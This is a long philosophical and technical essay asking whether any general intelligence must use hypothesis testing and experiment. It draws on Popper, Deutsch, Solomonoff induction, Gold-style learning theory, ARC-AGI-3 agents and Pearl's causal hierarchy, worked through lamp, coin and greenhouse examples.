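# Whether general intelligence implies particular research methods such as hypothesis testing

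## What would it mean for intelligence to imply a research method?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and reach goals across a wide range of unfamiliar problems, at human level or above. A research method is a repeatable way of getting from a question to a justified answer, whether or not the investigator can describe the method. Human scientists rely heavily on hypothesis testing, a family of methods in which they propose explanations, work out what they should observe if each were true, and run experiments to check. It is an open question whether every mind with general intelligence would do the same. Such a mind might have no other way of finding things out. Or it might do as well or better with methods that people rarely use, in which case the reliance on hypothesis testing would be particular to humans and their history.

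### Definitions can settle the answer in advance

Some definitions of general intelligence include a research method, so under them intelligence implies that method by definition. Most definitions don't include one. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reviewed six candidates (IQ scores, complex problem solving, reward, adaptation to an environment, learning efficiency and prediction), and none of them specifies a way of investigating the world. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence in 2007 as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition doesn't specify a method either, though *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that no system with finite resources could do well across so vast a range. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues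 also left method out in 2023, judging artificial general intelligence (AGI) by what a system can do, regardless of the processes it uses.

Other definitions favour particular methods. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) judge a machine by whether it matches a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities. Experimentation is not one of the ten, but reasoning is, and it includes induction and working out an unstated rule from feedback on one's guesses, which is close to weighing hypotheses. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) favours particular methods more strongly. The benchmark is a set of small video games without instructions, and its designers define AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. They measure efficiency by the number of moves a player makes, and reasoning between moves does not count against the player.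 A player who thinks hard and makes few moves therefore scores well, while one who blindly tries many options is, by design, rated less intelligent.

The strongest demands for method come from people who start with science. Bennett and Maruyama (2021), in *The Artificial Scientist*, take the Royal Society's motto, "take nobody's word for it", to mean that a scientist establishes truth by experiment, so their requirements for an artificial scientist include hypotheses, causal reasoning and experimental design. *Cargo Cult AI*, in Communications of the ACM, asks whether scientific thinking is the defining essence of intelligence. It says that nobody knows, but it expects a true AGI to devise experiments for testing hypotheses. It also says that human brains do not think scientifically by nature and have to learn how. Together, these two claims imply that anyone who never learned to think scientifically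 would lack general intelligence, which seems a good reason to keep method out of the definition.

### Three layers of "the scientific method"

Textbooks often present the scientific method as a fixed procedure of four or five steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Method* traces this picture partly to the philosopher John Dewey, who in 1910 described inquiry as feeling a difficulty, defining it, suggesting a solution, reasoning about what the suggestion would entail, and observing or experimenting further. Dewey meant this to describe inquiry in general, not just science. Historians have had little success finding a single procedure in the historical record. Woodcock (2014) quotes the chemist and Harvard president James Conant, who wrote in 1951 that "There is no such thing as the scientific method". The philosopher Paul Feyerabend later argued that any fixed rule would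 only hold science back.

What people put under the label falls into three layers.

*Inference* is the weighing of rival hypotheses against evidence. Its central operation is hypothesis testing, which means deriving a prediction from a hypothesis and checking whether the observed result counts for or against it. In Karl Popper's version, called conjecture and refutation, investigators propose bold guesses and try to show them false. Bayesian updating, a rival version, revises the probabilities of hypotheses in proportion to how well each predicted the evidence.

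*Action* is what the investigator does to the world to get evidence. An intervention sets a variable to a value, whereas an observer has to take whatever value it already has. In a controlled experiment, the investigator intervenes to change one factor, holds the others equal or balanced, and compares the results. This guards against confounders. A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together although neither affects the other.

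*Rules for communities* govern how investigators come to trust each other's results. They include blinding (keeping participants or researchers from knowing who received which treatment), replication by other teams, peer review, and significance tests. A significance test yields a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Statisticians developed these tests largely in the 1920s and 1930s but disagreed about their purpose. Ronald Fisher wanted to measure the evidence against a hypothesis, while Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a policy for deciding how to act that took account of which kind of mistake would be worse.

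These layers can occur separately in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes exploratory experiments, in which researchers intervene to find regularities before they have a theory to test, and high-throughput biology, in which teams collect enormous datasets partly because their instruments make it convenient. Both involve action with little hypothesis testing. Someone working alone could use both inference and action without peer review.

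### Experiment as one style among several

The historian A. C. Crombie gave a finer division. He distinguished six styles of scientific thinking in the European tradition:

- postulation and proof, as in Greek mathematics
- experiment, both to check postulates and to explore by measurement
- the construction of hypothetical models by analogy
- the ordering of variety by comparison and taxonomy
- the statistical analysis of populations, with the calculus of probabilities
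- the historical derivation of how things developed, with Darwin as the major figure

Ian Hacking took up this list for philosophy in *"Style" for Historians and Philosophers*, an essay he first gave as a talk in 1991. He says that all six styles are still thriving and that many inquiries combine several. He adds a laboratory style, in which people build apparatus to produce phenomena that they can use to test their models, and dates it to around the time of Robert Boyle's air pump in the seventeenth century. He also adds an Indo-Arabic style of reasoning by algorithm. *Crombie, Hacking and the Emergence of Two New Styles* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proposes two more, one of them built around very large datasets. Some successful sciences involve hardly any experiments. Hacking's example is cosmology, where researchers build models and check them against observations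 because they can almost never intervene in what they study.

Hacking does not count induction, deduction or inference to the best explanation as scientific styles of reasoning, because people everywhere reason in these ways. Scientific styles, such as that of the laboratory, began at particular times and places, and he thinks none of them had to arise. This is suggestive, but ways of reasoning that all people share may still be peculiar to people, and a list of styles drawn from European science is weak evidence about what a different kind of mind could do.

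### A lamp that will not light

An everyday case shows how many routes can lead to one answer. A lamp stays dark when its owner turns the switch. Suppose exactly one thing is wrong, and that she gives a dead bulb a probability of 1/2, a fault in the household circuit 1/4, and the cord and the switch 1/8 each. These are her prior, the probabilities a learner gives to hypotheses before seeing the evidence in question. She then notices that a plug-in clock on the same circuit is still running. A circuit fault would have stopped the clock, and the other faults would not. She sets the circuit to zero and scales up the rest in proportion, which gives the bulb 2/3 and the cord and switch 1/6 each. That is Bayesian updating in miniature. (Had the clock stopped too, the tripped circuit would have been a confounder: lamp and clock fail together, and neither affects the other.)

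She can also work out in advance which check should tell her the most. A check's expected information gain is the average amount, in bits, by which it would reduce her uncertainty. At the start, swapping in a good bulb would settle a fifty-fifty question, so its expected gain is one bit. Looking at the clock has an expected gain of about 0.81 bits, because she already expects it to be running, and swapping the cord about 0.54. But looking at the clock takes only a glance, so she may sensibly do that first.

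Swapping the bulb is an intervention. To make it a controlled experiment, she leaves the cord, switch and socket alone, and if the lamp lights, she puts the old bulb back to see whether the lamp goes dark again. Without this check, she might credit the new bulb when the lamp lit because she had jogged a loose plug while changing bulbs.

An owner with no opinion about why a lamp failed can replace the bulb, the fuse, the cord and the switch in turn until it lights. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that plays games in much the same way. It keeps a map of every game state it has reached, tries untested actions in order of how much the objects on screen stand out, and then takes the shortest known path to the nearest state with untested actions. It learns nothing in the usual sense. On a preview version of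 the benchmark, it solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels. With every method capped at 4,000 moves per game, it solved ten levels on the three private games, compared with five for an agent built on the language model GPT-4.1 and six for random play. Rudakov and colleagues write that success in these games requires forming and testing hypotheses, but their program has no component that does so.

An electrician might fix the lamp with a single swap because she remembers three lamps of the same model that died in the same way, each with a cracked switch. A neural network trained on a hundred thousand repair records might take a description of the lamp and output "replace the switch" without any intermediate step that a person could read as a hypothesis. Networks of this kind already do important work in science. The best known is AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. King (2026),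 in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, denies that valuable predictions make such a model a scientist, since people chose its problem, its data and its measure of success. In the lamp example, too, somebody had to open up earlier lamps before the electrician had cases to remember or the network had records to learn from.

### Which of these is hypothesis testing?

The owner who uses probabilities is testing hypotheses on any definition. Whether the others are depends on how broadly "hypothesis" and "test" are defined. Suppose any readiness to act counts as a hypothesis, and any result that changes the next action counts as a test. Then the man swapping parts tests the hypothesis "it is the bulb", the network tested millions of hypotheses during training, and a thermostat tests whether the room is cold. Every intelligent agent tests hypotheses under these definitions, but only because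 everything that responds to its surroundings does.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) sets out rules for labelling each step in the record of an AI research agent, a language model with tools that works in a loop through research steps such as coding, experiments and analysis. A hypothesis must be a revisable claim about the answer, such as "I think the answer is X". Repeating the task description does not qualify. A test is any information-seeking action, even looking something up, meant to evaluate a hypothesis or a judgment. Under these rules, the silent part-swapper has no hypotheses.

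That may be too strict, since a mind could hold a candidate answer without putting it into words. A better sign is whether the investigator can draw conclusions from a failure. When the new bulb leaves the lamp dark, the owner who was testing a hypothesis learns that the old bulb is probably fine. She can use it in the hall, and she now has more reason to suspect the cord and the switch. The part-swapper learns only what to try next. Both did the same thing to the lamp, but the difference between them shows up once the problem changes.

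Success alone is therefore poor evidence of which method a system used, and finding out requires examining how it succeeded. *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) reports that unintelligent strategies can get through all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. A single blind step is enough for ten of them, and repeating one action 50 to 200 times is enough for another eight. This may not hold for whole games. The benchmark's designers accept that random play will sometimes beat an easy opening level, and they tested later levels against a million steps of random play. Systems that build explicit models also do well on the benchmark. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent that uses its current model of the game to plan towards a goal and treats a failed plan as a counterexample to the model, which its designers call "goal-directed falsification". They reported a score of 78.4% in July 2026.

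### Three readings of "implies"

"Intelligence implies hypothesis testing" can be a claim about necessity, usefulness or inheritance. Each claim needs different evidence, and each can be true of one part of research practice but false of another. For example, any learner might have to weigh hypotheses, even if peer review is a purely human arrangement.

On the *necessity* reading, no learner could succeed without the method. A single counterexample would refute this, and the man who fixes a lamp by swapping parts looks like one, but his approach works because a lamp has few parts. In some ARC-AGI-3 games, a player can click any of 4,096 points at every step, and the program of Rudakov and colleagues broke down on levels with very large numbers of states. The claim is worth arguing about for learners that succeed across many unfamiliar problems with a limited number of tries. Supporting it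 would require a proof about all such learners, while a broadly capable system would refute it if researchers inspected the system carefully and found nothing that works as a hypothesis.

The weaker *usefulness* reading is that almost any capable agent would find the method useful and so adopt it. Bennett and Maruyama give the basic reason, which is that an agent able to run targeted experiments can learn much faster than one that waits for the same information to turn up by chance. Evidence could come from comparing the trials, time and errors that different methods take on the same problems, or from checking whether agents arrive at the method independently. If separate human cultures, other animals, and machines that never saw human writing all did so, usefulness would be the natural explanation. A capable agent that was free to experiment and regularly chose something else would count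 against this reading.

On the *inheritance* reading, machines test hypotheses only because people built them to, or because they learned from what people wrote. King describes two laboratory robots that illustrate the first case. Adam, which studied yeast genes, represented competing hypotheses in logic, chose experiments to tell them apart and revised their probabilities. Eve, which screened drugs, relied more on an automated search in which each round of results determined the next round of experiments. Both came out of the same research programme, and they differ because their designers wanted different things from them, so neither robot is evidence of what intelligence requires.

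Language models can acquire research methods from text, and this influence is harder to trace. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that 12 leading models from four providers converged on similar hypotheses in two fields of natural science. Shared training on human writing would produce this result, but so would each model competently finding the best explanation. Training a model without any scientific writing would help to distinguish these possibilities, though it would be expensive. A cheaper way to look for imitation would be to check whether a model copies habits that are of no use to it, such as treating a p-value of 0.05 as the line between real and unreal effects in a problem where nothing depends on that number.

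## Must every learner form and test hypotheses?

The philosopher Karl Popper held that nobody learns by observation alone, because a learner needs a guess before it can learn anything from an observation. If he was right, every mind that learns about the world, human or not, does so by forming hypotheses and rejecting the ones that fail, and the necessity reading is true of at least this part of research.

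### Why observation might need a guess first

The philosopher David Miller, in *Machine Guessing*, defends a version of Popper's argument that starts from a single success. Suppose a rat presses a lever and food appears. To learn from this, the rat has to expect food the next time it does the same thing. But any number of things could count as the same, because the rat pressed with its left paw, in the morning, while facing a window. Each way of classifying the event supports a different generalisation: levers bring food, left paws bring food, facing the window brings food. Nothing in the event shows which is right, so the rat either inherits a way of classifying events or guesses one. Miller concludes that "induction" does not name a definite process. Experience can still eliminate bad guesses, such as when the rat faces the window and gets no food.

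The physicist David Deutsch extends the argument to all possible minds. In "Creative Blocks", an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he wrote that people create explanations by conjecture and criticism, and that any artificial general intelligence would do so too. His book *The Beginning of Infinity* makes the same case at length. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) concludes that all thinking entities, "human or not, biological or artificial", must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way. He thinks Bayesian updating is inadequate for this because it can adjust existing guesses or choose among them but cannot create new ones.

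Deutsch uses the word "thinking" only for processes that create explanations, so a system that predicts well but explains nothing would not refute his claim. He also counts rejecting a theory because it explains badly as criticism, alongside testing it by experiment. So even if he is right, a mind could do much of its criticising without running any tests.

"Creative Blocks" also gives an example against induction. Deutsch recalls seeing a year that began with "19" on the calendar for thousands of consecutive days. When the year first began with "20", he was not surprised, though he should have been if he had learned about calendars by assuming that the future resembles the past.

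In *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a LessWrong forum discussion, several contributors reply that this argument applies only to the crudest kind of induction. A learner that had seen every year from 1900 to 1999 could notice that 0 follows 9 and that the digit to its left then goes up by one, which makes 2000 a plausible successor to 1999. A person has seen far more, including other counters rolling over. Another contributor answers that the amount of data does not matter, because someone who checked the calendar every second instead of every day would be no better prepared for the change.

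I think both are right and that Popper's point still holds. "The first two digits stay the same" and "digits roll over after 9" both fit every year up to 1999. The second is the better pattern to extend, but we can't tell that from the record of past years alone.

### Hume's problem and the need for a bias

David Hume identified the underlying difficulty in the eighteenth century. However often one event has followed another, it is logically possible that it won't next time. Pointing out that relying on past regularities has worked so far doesn't prove that it will keep working, because this assumes that past regularities will continue.

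In the 1990s, David Wolpert and other theorists expressed a related point mathematically in the no-free-lunch theorems. For example, suppose a learner sees three binary digits and has to predict the fourth, and all sixteen four-digit sequences are equally likely. Each three-digit opening, such as 111, is followed by 0 in one sequence and 1 in another. A learner that always predicts a repeat of the last digit is therefore right in eight of the sixteen sequences, and so is a learner that follows any other rule, such as always predicting a change.

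To beat chance, a learner has to favour some possibilities over others, and this preference, called an inductive bias, has to suit the learner's world. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) draws the general lesson that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions that let it succeed in some circumstances and make it fail in others. He adds that the exact theorems depend on how the problem and success are defined, and that weak enough definitions do allow a free lunch. The averaging also matters, because most long sequences are patternless noise, and a learner in an orderly world loses nothing by predicting noise badly.

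The philosopher of science John D. Norton argued in 2019 that no formal logic of induction, however good, could supply the missing assumptions. On his account, no non-trivial logic of this kind can capture all the inductive truths of a domain unless it draws on inductive content from outside that domain.

### Is a bias a hypothesis?

If every bias were a hypothesis, the no-free-lunch theorems would settle the matter in Popper's favour. Popperians seem to disagree about whether it is. Miller says that organisms inherit "universal hypotheses" in the form of expectations, along with a general expectation of finding some regularity. Deutsch is stricter. In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him about a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps on a door handle, although it has never seen another cat do so. Patel thought this looked like a theory followed by an experiment.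 Deutsch thought the cat was running a very sophisticated program from its genes, which would make the next cat do the same in the same circumstances.

To decide whether a learner's bias is a hypothesis, we can apply the test from the lamp example, which is whether the learner can draw conclusions when its expectation fails. A frog sees only moving objects. Its eyes fail the test because a frog that misses a motionless meal has no way to revise them, even though one could describe them as embodying the hypothesis that whatever matters to a frog moves. A statistician who fits straight lines to everything also has a bias. Her straight line is a hypothesis if she checks how far the points lie from it and switches to a curve when they bend away, but only a limitation if her software can fit nothing but lines and she never checks the fit.

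Biases can move from one group to the other, as when she buys better software. But no learner can test all of its assumptions at once, since it would need other assumptions to interpret the results. So the theorems show that every learner needs assumptions, but not that every learner needs hypotheses, which are assumptions the learner itself can give up.

### Learning without accepting or refuting anything

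Bayesians agree with Popper that learners need hypotheses but deny that learning consists of refuting them. Rudolf Carnap, whom Miller quotes, thought it better to see inductive reasoning as working out probabilities than as jumping to conclusions.

Suppose a bag holds three coins that land heads with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Someone draws one without looking and flips it three times. Each coin has a prior probability of 1/3, so the predicted probability of heads on the first flip is the average of the three coins' heads probabilities, 0.5. All three flips land heads.

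| Coin's probability of heads | Prior | Probability of three heads | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.008 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.125 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 1/3 | 0.512 | 0.79 |

The posteriors come from dividing each number in the third column by the column's sum, 0.645. To predict the fourth flip, the learner again averages the three coins' biases, using the posteriors as weights, and gets about 0.73. Its earlier predictions were 0.5, 0.62 and 0.69. The learner never accepted a coin or ruled one out, and 0.73 is not the bias of any coin in the bag.

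This is hypothesis testing by the definition used here, because each coin yields a prediction and each flip counts for or against it. It is not conjecture and refutation, because a long run of heads makes the 0.2 coin very improbable, but no finite run strictly refutes it.

Deutsch would describe the episode without probabilities. He told Patel he would say that an experiment adds to the repertoire of arguments against rival theories, not that it raises the credence of a theory. Three heads do give someone an argument against the 0.2 coin. But a person deciding whether to bet on the fourth flip wants a probability, and can't get one from a repertoire of arguments.

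His complaint about new guesses is harder to answer. Suppose the coin lands heads twenty times in a row. The learner then assigns a probability of more than 99.99% to the 0.8 coin and predicts heads with probability 0.8. Yet that coin would produce such a run only about 1% of the time. A person watching would start to wonder whether somebody had swapped in a two-headed coin, but the Bayesian learner can't consider that possibility because it was never on its list.

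One contributor to the LessWrong discussion mentions a remedy from the physicist E. T. Jaynes: reserve some probability for "other hypotheses". This would at least let the learner notice that something was wrong. But "other hypotheses" makes no definite prediction about the next flip, so the learner would still have to come up with the two-headed coin hypothesis before it could use it.

### Every computable hypothesis at once

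In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed the more drastic remedy of starting with every hypothesis a computer could express on the list. The learner predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. Each hypothesis is a computable rule that gives probabilities for the next digit. The learner gives every rule some positive prior weight, predicts with the weighted average, and updates the weights after each digit, as with the coins.

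Such a mixture has a strong guarantee. Charge a predictor for each outcome according to how improbable it had thought that outcome: one bit if it gave the outcome probability 1/2, two bits if 1/4, and so on. Sterkenburg proves that the mixture's total charge never exceeds that of any rule on its list by more than a fixed amount, which depends only on the rule's prior weight. For a rule with weight 1/1024 the limit is 10 bits, however long the sequence runs. For the coins, with weights of 1/3, it is about 1.6 bits. (Over the three heads, the mixture paid 2.2 bits and the 0.8 coin would have paid 1.0.)

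Solomonoff's method also favours simple rules. If random coin flips are fed to a universal computer as its program, a particular program of *n* digits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so sequences with short programs get more weight. Proponents take this as a mathematical foundation for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. Sterkenburg is sceptical, because which programs are short depends on the choice of universal computer. Sterkenburg also argues that the mixture succeeds because it includes every hypothesis, which is still true when the same mixture is written without referring to short programs.

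If this worked in practice, it would answer Deutsch's objection, at least for prediction, because a learner that begins with every guess never has to invent one. It would still depend on the assumption that some computable rule generates the data, which may not be true in nature.

No computer can carry the method out, though. Some programs print a few digits and then run forever without printing another. Alan Turing showed that no general procedure can identify all the programs that never finish, so the learner cannot rid its list of such programs beforehand. It can run all the programs side by side and improve its estimates as more of them produce output. But it never knows how accurate its estimates are, and a later estimate of the next digit's probability can be worse than an earlier one. Anyone who has to predict by a deadline must stop at some point, and Sterkenburg points out that if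 a computable rule decides when, the resulting predictor is no longer universal. Bennett and Maruyama note that researchers have nonetheless built working approximations of a theoretical agent based on the method. These can be useful, but each has blind spots, like any other learner.

### Putnam's argument against a universal learner

A cleverer design would not avoid the problem. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam, criticising Carnap's inductive logic, argued that no method could both run on a computer and eventually learn every computable pattern, though each demand is reasonable.

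The proof, in the simple form Sterkenburg gives, builds an endless sequence of 0s and 1s to defeat any proposed predictor. The first digit is 0 if the predictor gives 1 a probability above one half, and 1 otherwise. Each later digit is set by the same rule, after the predictor has been shown the digits before it. The predictor therefore never gives the actual next digit a probability above one half. Yet the sequence follows a definite rule, because anyone with a copy of the predictor could generate it.

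A second predictor that contains a copy of the first would get every digit right. It would have a nemesis of its own.

So even a learner that could count on living in a computable world would need a bias. The argument doesn't show that any real learner will face an environment that runs a copy of its software and does the opposite of what it predicts. The weather doesn't work that way, though a rival trader or a military opponent might try it.

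### Learning by elimination

In the 1960s, E. Mark Gold formalized the question of what a learner can achieve with a given set of possibilities. The learner sees the values of an unknown function in order, f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on, and from time to time outputs a computer program as its conjecture. It succeeds if, after finitely many changes of mind, it settles permanently on a program that computes the function, though it may never be able to tell that it has done so. Case, Jain and Ngo Manguelle (1994), in *Refinements of Inductive Inference by Popperian and Reliable Machines*, interpret the function as a natural phenomenon, each input as an experiment and each program as an explanation.

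In Gold's basic method, learning by enumeration, the learner works through a list of programs and always conjectures the first one that fits all the values seen so far. Suppose the list begins with "always 0", "n" and "n squared", and the values arrive as 0, 1, 4. The first value fits "always 0". The second refutes it, so the learner moves to "n". The third refutes that, so the learner moves to "n squared". If the right program is on the list, the learner will reach it, because each wrong program ahead of it eventually fails. This is a nearly pure case of conjecture and refutation. Enumeration can learn every polynomial, but *Strong Separation of Learning Classes* notes that no machine can learn all computable functions in Gold's sense.

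The method needs every program on the list to give an answer for every input. *Probabilistic Inductive Inference*, a survey, distinguishes two ways a conjecture can be wrong. It may give a wrong value, which the learner can discover by running the program and comparing its output with the data. Or it may give no value, which causes more trouble because a program that hasn't given an answer yet might still give one.

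Theorists call a learner Popperian if every conjecture it makes, whatever data it receives, is a program that produces an output for every input. If such a conjecture is wrong, a finite number of checks will refute it. Case and colleagues show that Popperian learners can learn exactly the families of functions that can be learned by enumeration from some computer-generated list of such programs.

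### What refutability costs

Requiring every conjecture to be refutable limits what a machine can learn. Some families of functions are learnable in Gold's sense but not by any Popperian machine, a result that goes back to John Case and Carl Smith in 1983.

The proof uses functions that describe themselves. Programs can be numbered, and in this family the first value of each function, f(0), is the number of a program that computes the whole function. To learn the family, a learner only has to read f(0) and output that program, which it never needs to revise. This learner is not Popperian, because for a function outside the family, f(0) may be the number of a program that never produces an output.

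For any Popperian machine, we can build a function that it fails to learn. The function's first value is the number of its own program, which a theorem by Stephen Kleene allows the program to use. To get each later value, we run the machine on the values so far, compute the next value its current conjecture predicts, and add one. The machine's conjectures give a value for every input, so this calculation always finishes. The function therefore has a value everywhere and belongs to the self-describing family. But the machine wrongly predicts every value after the first, so it never learns the function.

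The same trick fails against the trivial learner. That learner conjectures the function's own program, so the next value would have to be one more than itself. The calculation never ends, so no second value appears and there is no function for the learner to get wrong. The trick works against the Popperian machine because its conjectures are programs that always return a value, so an adversary can run them without getting stuck.

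The family is contrived, since no natural phenomenon begins with a description of its own law. The successful learner forms a hypothesis but never tests it, so it is a counterexample to the claim that every learner must test hypotheses. It can skip the tests only because its first guess is bound to be right within the family. That is an extremely helpful bias, and an investigator of unfamiliar problems can't expect to have one like it.

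How much a demand for refutability limits learning also depends on how strict the demand is. Case and colleagues describe a single machine that can learn every computable function under looser rules. It may make finitely many conjectures that give no answer for some inputs. After that, it may keep switching between programs as long as each is right about all but finitely many inputs. Requiring refutability only in the long run is therefore compatible with learning every computable function, though an investigator might wait a very long time for a useful conjecture.

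Real systems usually set a time limit for programs that run without producing an answer. Andrew Cropper and Rolf Morel's program Popper, for example, learns logical rules from positive and negative examples. *Learning Higher-Order Programs without Meta-Interpretive Learning* (2021) describes how Popper generates a candidate rule, tests it on the examples, and turns each failure into constraints that also rule out other candidates. *Learning programs by learning from failures* (2020) proves the method correct only when every candidate is certain to finish. In practice, the designers enforce a timeout and treat any candidate that exceeds it as a failure, so Popper can reject a correct rule because it takes too long.

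*Falsifiable implies Learnable* (2014) argues that learning theory also supports Popper's intuitions about falsifiability, including his view that evidence never confirms a theory. Roughly, if a theory could have accommodated any data, fitting the data so far is no reason to trust it. The paper concludes that inductive inference needs further assumptions, so Hume's problem remains.

### Learners that only predict

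All of Gold's learners output explicit conjectures. The neural network in the lamp example outputs only an answer, so it might seem to work without hypotheses.

A theorem in Case and colleagues makes that escape look doubtful, at least for an idealised predictor. They consider machines that see a function's values so far and guess the next one. A machine must always produce a guess, whatever values it sees, and it learns the function if all its guesses are correct from some point on. Such machines can learn exactly the same families of functions as Popperian machines.

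The proof converts each kind of machine into the other. A Popperian machine becomes a predictor by running its current conjecture on the next input. A predictor yields a Popperian machine whose conjecture is a program that repeats the values seen so far, uses the predictor to generate the next one, feeds that prediction back in as if it had been observed, and continues this way indefinitely. Because the program always produces an output and predicts every future value, it is a refutable hypothesis. Anyone with access to the predictor can extract it.

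This is a clear but weak sense in which a predictor of this kind has a hypothesis, even if nobody put one there. The predictor may never extract that hypothesis, compare it with a rival, or work out where the two would disagree, and it doesn't need to as long as the data keep arriving by themselves. But a learner that has to choose its next observation needs at least two candidate answers that lead it to expect different results, so that it can estimate an experiment's expected information gain.

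## When can observation not replace experiment?

A learner can predict many things by observation alone, such as when the sun will set or which digit comes next in a sequence. But to pursue goals, it also has to know what will happen if it acts, and even unlimited observation may not be enough to learn this.

Take a greenhouse with a fan and a pump. Let X be 1 when the fan is running and Y be 1 when the pump is running. Someone who has watched the greenhouse for years finds that each runs half the time and that they agree 90% of the time. She can think of three explanations:

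- *X causes Y.* The fan starts and stops at random, and its motor drives the pump, which matches the fan 90% of the time.
- *Y causes X.* The pump starts and stops at random, and its motor drives the fan, which matches the pump 90% of the time.
- *A confounder causes both.* A hidden thermostat is on half the time, and the fan and the pump each match it about 94.7% of the time, independently of each other.

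Under all three explanations, both machines run 45% of the time, neither runs 45% of the time, and each runs alone 5% of the time. Any given observation is therefore equally probable under all three. If she initially gives each explanation a probability of 1/3, Bayesian updating will leave them at 1/3 however many observations she makes.

Now she switches the fan on herself. This overrides whatever normally controls it, so a running fan is no longer a sign of what the pump or the thermostat is doing.

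| Explanation | Pump runs when she sees the fan running | Pump runs when she starts the fan | Fan runs when she starts the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Confounder | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose an observer notices that a fan and a pump tend to run at the same time. Starting the fan herself can show whether the fan makes the pump run. If it doesn't, she has to start the pump to find out whether the pump makes the fan run or something else makes both run.

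### How much one trial should teach her

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed measuring an experiment by how much it should reduce uncertainty on average. The uncertainty H of a set of probabilities *p*, in bits, is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. The expected information gain of an experiment with possible results *y* is then

H(hypotheses) − Σ P(*y*) × H(hypotheses given *y*).

With three equally probable explanations, she starts with log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, of uncertainty. If she starts the fan, the pump should run with probability (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or 0.633. If it does, the probability of "X causes Y" rises to 0.47, the other two fall to 0.26 each, and 1.524 bits of uncertainty remain. If it doesn't, "X causes Y" falls to 0.09, the others rise to 0.45 each, and 1.349 bits remain. Weighted by the probability of each result, the average remaining uncertainty is 1.460 bits, so the expected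 gain is about 0.125 bits. The expected gain from another passive observation is zero, because no result would change her probabilities.

One trial provides only an eighth of a bit, but repeated trials provide more. If she starts the fan twenty times and the pump runs in eighteen of them, the probability that X causes Y rises from 1/3 to more than 99.8%.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about the world into three levels, which he calls association, intervention and counterfactuals. He pairs them with seeing, doing and imagining.

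Seeing covers questions such as how likely the pump is to be running given that the fan is running, or P(Y=1 | X=1). Doing covers how likely the pump is to run if somebody starts the fan, which Pearl writes as P(Y=1 | do(X=1)). Imagining covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether the pump would have run last night, when both machines were off, if the fan had been on. In Pearl's scheme, answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

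*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical drug for which the levels of the hierarchy seem to support contradictory advice. The survival rate is 43 percentage points higher among patients who take the drug than among those who don't. Yet if everyone had to take it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. The drug does more harm than good across the whole population, but the doctors had been good at picking out the patients it would help. At the level of imagining, if the untreated patients had taken the drug, about 2% of those who died would have lived, and about 90% of those who survived would have died.

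Experiments can't settle every question of this last kind. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) gives an abstract example that can be restated as a drug trial. Suppose half of all patients recover only if they take a drug, and the other half recover only if they don't. In any large trial, half the treated patients and half the untreated ones will recover. A drug that does nothing would produce the same results if patients had a 50% chance of recovering anyway. Yet with the first drug, every patient's recovery depends on whether they take it. Knowing which drug it is wouldn't help a doctor decide what to give the next patient, unless she can tell the two kinds of patient apart, but a court would need to know in order to decide whether the drug killed someone.

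### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem generalises the greenhouse problem. It concerns structural causal models, which give each variable a rule for computing its value from its direct causes and random background influences. For almost all such models, complete information at one level of the hierarchy leaves some questions at the next level unanswered. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a model whose probabilities were picked at random would have zero probability of being one. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright expressed the idea informally as "no causes in, no causes out".

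Ibeling and Icard show that, without assumptions, observational data never fix the effects of every possible intervention. The greenhouse shows why, because its three explanations can also be mixed. The fan might partly drive the pump while a thermostat also links them. In 45% of cases both are already running, so switching the fan on changes nothing and the pump keeps running. In another 5% the fan is already running but the pump isn't, so the pump stays off. In the remaining half the fan is off, and she has no record of what the pump would have done with the fan on. The pump might have run in all of those cases or in none, so the probability that it runs when she starts the fan could be anything from 0.45 to 0.95.

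If the fan and the pump had shown no correlation at all, the same reasoning would give a range of 0.25 to 0.75. A lack of correlation therefore does not prove that the fan has no effect, because a hidden cause could be cancelling it out.

There are some exceptions where experiments can answer counterfactual questions. If the pump always copied the fan without error, experiments would reveal what it would have done last night. Ibeling and Icard's topological version of the theorem shows that these exceptions are "meager", a technical term which implies that every exception has non-exceptions arbitrarily close to it in the space of possible experimental results. Therefore, no statistical test could verify an assumption strong enough to justify all counterfactual inferences, even with unlimited data from every conceivable experiment. They compare their results to the no-free-lunch theorems,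 since causal inference also depends on assumptions the learner must supply.

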